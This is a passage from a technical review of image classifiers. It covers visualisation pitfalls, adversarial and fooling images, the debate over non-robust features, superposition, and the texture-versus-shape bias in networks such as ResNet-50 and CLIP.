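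Their "fooling circuit" combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for pictures under optimisation. With k a very large number, the circuit in effect computes

B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

When the input is a photograph, E = 1 suppresses B, so A responds to feathers. During optimisation, E = 0 suppresses C, so A responds to doughnuts. Anyone who visualises A therefore sees a doughnut, although A does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of the Inception-V1 network such a circuit, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

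A second trick needs no detector. Optimised pictures usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive when activations are in the normal range and dominate above it. This made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

An invariant image could mislead in the same way. Suppose a researcher starts from noise and searches for an image that produces the same response in unit A as a photograph of a feather. The search could return a picture of a doughnut, even though the unit would never respond the same way to photographs of the two objects. An invariant image always shows something about the network, but it may not show how the network classifies ordinary pictures.

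The networks that researchers normally study have no fooling circuits added to them, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar separation in an unmodified Inception-V1. They compared activations at each layer on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a class was about as similar to photographs of other classes as to photographs of its own, and the similarity rose only in the last third. They conclude that this kind of visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images.

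Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be learned from the images that give a unit its highest and lowest responses. Suppose someone knows both images and the unit's response to each. If they guess the midpoint of the two responses for every other image, they will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network with the same two extremes can respond quite differently to other images. Such a method can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response to a new image will be nearer the highest or the lowest. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. They therefore still recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

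Their layer-by-layer comparison would also be useful for invariant images if it accounted for how much ordinary photographs differ. A metamer from a late layer usually differs from the reference image in earlier layers, just as two photographs of different geese differ from each other there. The metamer's difference is suspicious only if it is much larger than the difference between the photographs.

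### When the search fails

A search can fail to match the target response, and the picture it produces is then not an invariant image. This may have happened with the standard ResNet-50's deep-layer metamers in Tausani and colleagues' comparison. Feather and colleagues checked their matches and also tried different optimisation procedures, which somewhat changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly.

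A search can also miss a troubling picture that exists. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that after about 10 steps of Level Set Traversal, the picture is still visibly different from the target. If each step covers 1% of the remaining distance, 10 steps cover only about a tenth of the way. Someone who stopped there might have concluded that the network kept its "goose" label only for pictures of geese. A failed search is therefore weak evidence in a network's favor unless the same search, with the same effort, succeeds on other networks.

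### What forced-choice tests measure

People still have to judge the pictures, and a dispute over Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images shows how much the design of the test matters. Fooling images have no reference image, but they also require a test of whether people see what a network's label implies.

Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 of the patterned images, each with the network's label and one random label from the set, and asked which label the machine had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. When the researchers instead asked "What is this?", 90% did. They concluded that human and machine classification of adversarial images are robustly related.

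Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how Zhou and Firestone counted participants. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who agreed with the network on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who agreed on exactly one. Someone who guesses among the 48 labels will agree on one image on average, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would be counted. The real participants agreed on an average of just under 5 images, or 10%, compared with 2% by guessing. None of the 335 people in the two experiments agreed on half or more of the images.

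Both sets of figures are correct. The share of participants above chance shows that there is some relation, and the average agreement shows that it is weak. The relation also varied between images, since a few, such as one of a chain-link fence, looked like the object, while agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images in the first of these experiments.

Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and offered people four labels for each, varying the alternatives to the network's label. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. With alternatives that matched a visible feature of the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. One image, for example, contained a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had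 been over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

The researchers picked these alternatives by eye because they seemed to fit the images, so low agreement is not surprising and doesn't mean that people saw nothing relevant. The orange curve evidently narrowed the choice to a group of classes. With random alternatives, this looked like recognition of one class.

How the images were made also matters. In Zhou and Firestone's test of eight images resembling television static, people picked the right image for a label 29% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images for AlexNet and ResNet-18, people agreed with the networks only at chance level, and no image scored significantly above chance. They also tested images that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way. When the alternatives looked similar,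 people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, so the networks' agreement with one another did not mean that people would agree with them.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this criticism. They doubted that their participants would have recognised most of the images without a list of labels. They also pointed out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A classifier's output cannot show this difference because the classifier must always assign a label.

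The same bias favours the network in the 16-way metamer experiments. If a picture's colours leave only four plausible answers, someone who recognises nothing will still be right 25% of the time instead of 6.25%. When researchers want to show that people see a new object in an invariant image, the bias works against the network, because a lucky guess of "dog" would count as evidence of a mismatch.

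Zhou and Firestone also note that people may miss a faint pattern because of the limits of their eyes or the display, not because they recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues reply that acuity cannot be the main explanation, since the same algorithm makes some images that people can interpret and others that they cannot, and other attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose. When an image differs from a photograph of a terrier by 2 brightness levels, acuity may well explain why people see only the dog, but it does not explain why the network gives the faint difference more weight than the dog.

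### Controls for a sound study

A study should first check that people and the network receive the same picture. An optimiser can adjust a pixel by much less than one brightness level, and some attacks use values that no screen can display. The study should save each result as an ordinary image file, reload it and measure the network's response again, which would catch matches that exist only in the unrounded numbers. It should report the remaining mismatch beside the typical difference between two photographs of the same class.

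To find out which features the network ignores, researchers need to vary the visible content and the faint detail separately. For a goose and a terrier, they would test each animal with faint detail that favours "goose", with faint detail that favours "terrier", and with as much of the faint detail removed as possible. They also need to record the logits, not just the chosen class, to detect partial effects. Removing the faint detail has to leave ordinary photographs recognisable to the network, and the comparison has to cover many reference images.

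The search should be compared with at least one other method. If the main search is biased toward natural-looking pictures, a second should omit that bias and a third should look specifically for matches that people reject. Running the same searches on an untrained network of the same design would show which oddities appear without learning. Other trained networks should also classify the resulting images, to show whether a mismatch is specific to one set of weights.

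Researchers should choose the test pictures at random, or before anyone looks at them, since Dujmović and colleagues could move agreement from well above chance to below it by choosing different images of the same ten classes. Participants should name what they see before they are shown any labels, then choose from a list that includes plausible wrong answers and "none of these". Researchers should report the average accuracy and the score for each image, along with scores for the untouched photographs. Feather and colleagues always looked at examples informally before running an experiment, and found that these checks revealed the largest effects but did not reliably predict the rest.

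## Are the patterns that classifiers use and people miss real features?

When a network labels an image that looks like a terrier "goose" because of a faint pattern, the pattern may be a quirk of that network's weights, or it may also occur in ordinary photographs of geese. Ilyas and colleagues argued for the second possibility in 2019, when they attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features. Training only for accuracy does not favor a tail over an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see. The claim started a debate that is still going on, mostly because of one odd experiment.

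### Training a network on wrong labels

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, here a ResNet-50.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by taking the next class in the list.
3. Alter the picture slightly, until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

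For CIFAR-10, each change had an L2 size of at most 0.5, which is about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per value if spread evenly over the picture. To a person, the pictures look unchanged and the labels look wrong. In the next-class version, every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". Someone who learned from the visible animals would call an ordinary deer a dog and get every test picture wrong.

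The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine, such as "dog" and "bird". More than half of the 203 are dog breeds, so the results are easier to interpret on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. The new networks also reached 55% (random targets) and 44% (next class) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set on which ordinary networks do somewhat worse than on the original. The patterns they had learned therefore also work on images outside the original test set.

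In the next-class version, the faint patterns and the visible objects lead to different labels on ordinary test pictures. The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label that the visible object had carried in training (such as "dog" for a deer) 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a robust network in step 3, the new network gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the visible object's training label 65.5% of the time. A robust network is hard to fool with changes this small, so the pictures altered to fool it contained few faint patterns that predicted the new label.

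### Why this counts as evidence

In the toy example with geese and terriers, adding a faint pattern fooled both classifiers, although only the second had learned a pattern that occurs in ordinary photographs. A successful attack alone therefore doesn't show whether a classifier has learned such a pattern.

Relabelling can show whether these patterns are real features. A new network trained on altered terriers labelled "goose" and altered geese labelled "terrier" may learn that a positive pattern means "goose". If ordinary photographs contain none of the pattern, this rule won't help the network classify them. If they contain a little of it, the rule gives the right answer. The high accuracy on ordinary photographs suggests that real networks are at least partly like the second toy classifier.

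The argument that networks rely on non-semantic features combines two observations. Altering the patterns changed the original network's answer, so that network responds to them, and the new network's accuracy shows that they predict the label in unaltered pictures. The 43.7% figure shows that the patterns are enough for moderate accuracy when the visible object points to the wrong label. It does not measure the share of an ordinary network's decisions that depend on them. In an ordinary photograph, the patterns and the object usually agree, and the experiment does not measure how much a network relies on each.

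### A training set of invariant images

A companion experiment is even closer to the search for invariant images. For each training picture, Ilyas and colleagues took another picture, chosen at random, and adjusted it until a network's activations at the second-to-last layer roughly matched those for the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Because the starting picture was random, whatever remained of it could not help predict the label.

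Pictures generated to match a robust network's activations looked like the labelled pictures. Those generated to match the activations of a standard network tended to look more like the starting pictures, as in the hidden-layer attacks of Sabour and colleagues. For example, a picture might look like a ship but be labelled a frog, and produce nearly the same activations in the network's late layers as a picture of a frog.

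The researchers then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each set. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10's unaltered test pictures and on the same pictures after attacks with two different L2 limits.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
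| Ordinary training, pictures matched in a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures matched in a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to invariant images. A new network trained on such pictures classified 87.68% of ordinary pictures correctly, so it learned from what they share with their reference images, however little of that people can see. Some visible trace of the labelled pictures may have helped. When the search started from noise instead, accuracy was only 45.60%. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this may be because those training pictures were so unlike ordinary ones.

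The third row is their evidence that vulnerability depends partly on the data, because ordinary training on a filtered dataset produced a network with some resistance to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that this resistance was limited when they tested networks trained on a dataset of this kind with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy was about 19% under L2 changes of up to 0.5, close to the original result, but only about 12% under L∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels. Adversarial training on the original pictures gives far more resistance than filtering the data.

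### Leaks and copies

Small changes cannot reverse a robust feature, but they can strengthen or weaken it slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, a cat labelled "cat" ends up at 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" at 0.9, while the dogs end up at −0.9 and −1.1. If "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average product of label and feature rises from 0 to

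(1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1.1) / 4 = 0.1.

A new network could learn from this faint trace of an ordinary, visible feature. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this trace could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this and reply that the next-class version was designed to exclude it. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average product in the example is −0.9, so a classifier would learn to associate the visible feature with the wrong class. The test with a robust network also roughly indicates the leak's size. With random targets, it reached 25.2% on CIFAR-10, even though a robust network's perturbations should contain more of the visible features than a standard network's. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole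 63.3%.

Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one, since networks can also learn from other kinds of mislabelled data. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It may well be copying features, as they hypothesize, but a network that copied features with no predictive value would do badly on ordinary pictures.

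### Perturbations that teach nothing

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He reasoned that an ordinary attack on a picture of a dog, with "plane" as its target, might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. To avoid this, he looked for changes that fool one network f while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the correct answer. For a picture x with correct label y and target class t, his attack minimises

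L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss and fᵢ are the ten other networks.

With L∞ changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks. In the table, "faint patterns" means that the new network labeled ordinary test pictures correctly, and "visible objects" means that it labeled them as the next class in the list.

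| Attack used to make the training set | Followed faint patterns | Followed visible objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures from Nakkiran's perturbations, so an attack's success does not prove that it used a predictive pattern. The results for standard attacks in his table also weaken Engstrom and colleagues' claim that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, for which they cite their own 43.7% against 16.2%. With Nakkiran's L∞ attack, the network relied more on the visible objects. Which kind of feature dominates evidently depends on how the researcher makes the perturbations.

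Nakkiran also constructed a task with no subtle patterns. Each picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 that had fitted 10,000 such pictures almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on nearly every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. This weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, since the same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

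Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases, and Engstrom and colleagues welcome the result. They claim that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples as long as predictive, fragile patterns remain. They also point out that the perturbations that failed to transfer to other networks were the ones that networks could not learn from. In the original paper, the network designs that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by attacks made using the ResNet-50. Both findings fit the idea that attacks transfer when networks have learned the same patterns.

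Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. If 100 times a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs is added to a robust measure of furriness, the new measure predicts the label as well as furriness does, and a tiny change can reverse it. It therefore meets the definition, even though the part that predicts the label is entirely visible. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. With such a mixture, an attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn to link furriness with the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports their view better than the definition does.

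### Useful to which learners?

Predicting a label is a low standard for calling a feature real. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, examines whether the features that classifiers use and people miss are real aspects of the world or artefacts. Li and colleagues propose a stricter, testable standard, under which a truly useful feature should help under several training objectives, not just when a network learns from labels.

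They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 from networks trained with labels. They then trained new networks on each version with four objectives: predicting labels, matching different views of a picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For the three objectives that use no labels, they trained a simple linear classifier on the finished network. They divided the accuracy for each objective by the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the networks had the same design, but transferred well between networks of different designs that had all learned from labels.

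Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one objective. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training pictures of one class. The comparison goes too far, because nobody added these patterns and they predict the labels of new, unaltered pictures. A faint pattern that mainly helps separate ten named classes is of little use to a network learning to fill in hidden patches, so the pattern can be predictive even though that network fails to learn it.

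Their reverse test supports this reading. When they extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network trained on them reached 60.0%, while one trained with labels reached only 18.7%. Networks trained with different objectives seem to use different faint patterns, which is a good reason not to treat these patterns as a general description of the object. It also fits the finding that people don't need them.

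### Features that share directions

The patterns may also look like noise because of how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 512 activations can represent thousands of features if each one corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement is called superposition. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j reads

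aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

This sum is called interference, and it stays small in ordinary pictures because most features are absent. An attacker can make it large by raising many features slightly. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "goose" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the "goose" reading, without adding anything that resembles a goose.

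Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoder rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks nudge many unrelated features.

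Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled the overlap more directly. Their small networks had to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions the theory predicts. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data made separately trained networks arrange their features in almost the same way.

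Stevinson and colleagues found the same structure in vision transformers, but mainly in those that had to represent the classes in few dimensions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the overlap between class directions correlated with an attack's side effects on the other classes at 0.89 when the transformer had a two-dimensional bottleneck, and at 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional version was also much less accurate, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, produced a similar effect without an explicit bottleneck. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

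On this account, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction, so fragility is not a property of the pattern in the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can still learn from the relabelled pictures because the perturbations in them combine useful features that interfere with one another. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

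The two accounts are compatible, and the early critics mostly extended the 2019 findings rather than overturning them. Little doubt remains that standard attacks alter patterns that predict labels and that people miss, and that other attacks don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* therefore treats the two kinds of attack separately. It is still unclear how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on these patterns.

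### When nobody knows which patterns matter

Anyone can confirm that a relabelled picture of a cat still shows a cat, but even a specialist may not know every visible sign of a disease in a medical image. In April 2026, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and CT slices (*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*).

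They used random target classes and L∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels. The new networks scored well above chance on all five sets, including 59.2% on the tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where it gives 50%. All figures are averages over classes, so that common classes don't dominate. Random targets allow the leak that Goh described, so these networks may not have relied on non-robust features alone, although the paper says they did.

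The researchers also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, on ordinary test images and on images with artificial damage such as blur, noise and altered contrast. The table gives the results for the two sets with the clearest differences.

| Images | Training | Ordinary test images | Damaged test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
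| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

In these comparisons, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images and raised it on damaged images for every set except the chest X-rays. Under AutoAttack, the standard networks classified almost no images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. Mouton and colleagues attribute the differences to non-robust features, which is probably right in part. But adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so the 12-point loss on tissue samples doesn't isolate what the faint patterns contribute.

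They recommend choosing between the two kinds of network based on where a hospital will use it, and think that non-robust features probably make a network less trustworthy because a doctor can't check them. With photographs, there is good reason to reject a pattern that people can't see, because people's agreement defines what counts as a goose. But whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what people can see, so a faint pattern in a tissue sample could be an early sign that no pathologist has described, or a trace of the scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients.

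A real sign of disease and a trace left by the scanner would both raise accuracy on test images from the same source. Artificially damaging the images doesn't show which one a classifier uses, since blur would erase either just as readily. Images from other hospitals and machines would be more informative, and Mouton and colleagues say a test on independently collected data still has to be done. A pattern that still predicted the disease in those images would deserve a pathologist's attention, even if nobody could yet see it.

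## Do classifiers go by texture rather than shape?

Texture is easier to study than a faint pattern that predicts a disease, because people can see texture but not the pattern. They rarely rely on an animal's fur or skin, though, when its outline suggests a different animal. A network that relies on texture could keep the label "elephant" for a picture in which everyone sees a cat.

### A cat with elephant skin

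Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) go by texture or shape. They used cue-conflict images, in which the outline belongs to one class and the surface to another. They made the images by style transfer, which keeps one picture's content, as captured by a trained network's activations, and imposes another picture's style, as captured by Gram matrices like those in *MAME*. When they combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

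If the close-up of skin is the reference image, the cat with elephant skin is an invariant image for the chosen class, but people assign it to a different class. This mismatch is unlikely to come from a faint pattern tailored to the network's weights, because nobody searched for an image that would fool this particular network.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, spread evenly over 16 categories. For man-made objects, the texture was often a picture of many of the objects side by side, such as bottles. They kept only pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 images. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

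Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

These percentages are shape-bias scores. If S answers name the shape's class and T answers name the texture's class, then

shape bias = S / (S + T).

Suppose two networks each classify 20 cue-conflict images.

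| Network | Shape's class | Texture's class | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 8 | 25% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 16 | 75% |

B's score is three times A's, but B recognises no more shapes than A. Its score is higher only because it is worse at recognising textures, and the score leaves out 16 of B's 20 answers.

Real scores leave out similar differences. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a standard ResNet-50 named the shape's class for 11.7% of the images and the texture's class for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%, which excludes the roughly 40% of its answers that matched neither. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 that had first learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, against 21.9% for a comparable network trained with class labels. Its score was higher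 mostly because it named the texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%), as it named the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%).

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet itself encourages networks to use texture. A network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. A network can therefore do much of the task without using an object's overall shape.

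To make texture useless, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The small-patch network reached a top-five accuracy of only 10.0% on this new dataset, called Stylized-ImageNet, even when it was trained on it. A ResNet-50 trained on the same dataset reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the network's design evidently doesn't force it to rely on texture.

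Training only on repainted photographs lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds, followed by more training on ordinary photographs, gave 76.7%. Geirhos and colleagues also found that the network trained only on repainted photographs withstood most of the distortions they tried better than a standard network did, which they attribute to its use of shape. But on a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of damage, its average error was slightly higher than the standard network's (77.3 against 76.7), while training on both kinds of photograph reduced the error to 69.3. The variety of the training pictures may therefore matter as much as the preference for shape. Feather and colleagues found that training on repainted photographs does not make metamers from late layers recognisable.

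### Crops and blur

Hermann and colleagues traced part of the texture bias to how ordinary photographs are cropped for training. Networks are usually trained on a random piece of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, which may contain a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann's team used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then trained for longer, made each random crop cover at least 64% of the picture, and gave many pictures distorted colours, blur or added noise. Shape bias rose to 62.2%, and this time the network recognised more shapes, naming the shape's class for 38.3% of the images instead of 11.7%. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

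A network that classifies a cat with an elephant's texture as "elephant" may still have information about the cat's shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. It identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network is therefore not invariant to shape at that layer, and when it outputs the texture's class, the texture has probably outweighed the shape.

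### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the cue-conflict test. The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of contour. It covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the object does. The human participants chose between icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

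A control experiment in the 2018 paper lends some support to the second objection. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures into the outlines of objects and left the background white. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, the contours of an object's parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

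Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. The table shows the share of their original accuracy they kept.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
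| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

However, the test didn't remove equal amounts of each cue. By the paper's measures, a filter of nearly the same strength as the test's left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the local shape. Accuracy might fall more after the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture. Comparing observers is safer, since they all saw the same pictures. Smoothing the texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and barely changed people's, so this network depends on texture more than people do.

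Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. A group of bottles counts as texture in the 2018 experiment, but each bottle has a contour, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. They suggest that the networks' cue-conflict answers may have reflected local shape. Whichever term is used, the basic ResNet-50 relies more on small-scale structure than people do.

### Preference and dependence

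The two tests can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose one chooses between "cat" and "elephant" using

score = shape + 1.5 × texture,

where each cue is 1 for a cat, −1 for an elephant and 0 if it is missing. A positive score means "cat".

| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 2.5 | cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | −0.5 | elephant |
| Cat with its texture removed | 1 | cat |
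| Cat with its shape removed | 1.5 | cat |

This classifier classifies by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is zero. But it loses no accuracy when the texture is removed, because shape alone is enough.

Conversely, a classifier can have a high shape bias and still need texture for many ordinary photographs. One that used the outline whenever it was visible, and texture otherwise, would have a shape bias of 100% on cue-conflict images, because they show whole objects. But if only 40% of ordinary photographs showed a clear outline, it would have to guess on the other 60% once the texture was removed.

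A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, so it helps predict how the network will treat a cat-shaped cushion with a leopard print. A removal test measures how much accuracy depends on a cue when the others remain, which is more relevant when a camera takes blurry pictures. Neither test measures how much each cue contributes to the answer for an ordinary photograph, where the cues agree.

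The features a network depends on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, the medical networks generally depended more on colour and the aerial and satellite networks more on texture.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the original images. When 88 people tried to name the cues, their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes available, convolutional networks gave the shape's class for just 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%.

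Kim and colleagues' replacement test presents shape and texture in separate pictures. Each cue's score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank the network gives the correct class, so first place counts as 1 and fourth as 0.25. A standard ResNet-50's texture score made up 0.49 of the two scores' total, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This is good evidence that the network can use both cues, but it doesn't show that the network would have no preference when they conflict. The result also depends on the classes chosen, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture.

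### Larger vision encoders

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports the shape bias of vision encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into vectors for other programs to use. A large, openly available version of CLIP scores 0.60, and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, scores 0.87, compared with 0.96 for people.

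They then blurred the test pictures slightly, and CLIP's score rose to 0.96 without any further training. Its accuracy across a wider set of distorted and stylised pictures fell from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. The network could evidently recognise the shapes already, and fine detail in the pictures had tipped its answers towards texture. Wolff and colleagues argue that the human eye and early visual system apply a similar blur when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If so, part of the original gap arose because people never received all the texture that the networks did. (The same effect can account for the high shape bias of Imagen, a generative classifier that shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels.)

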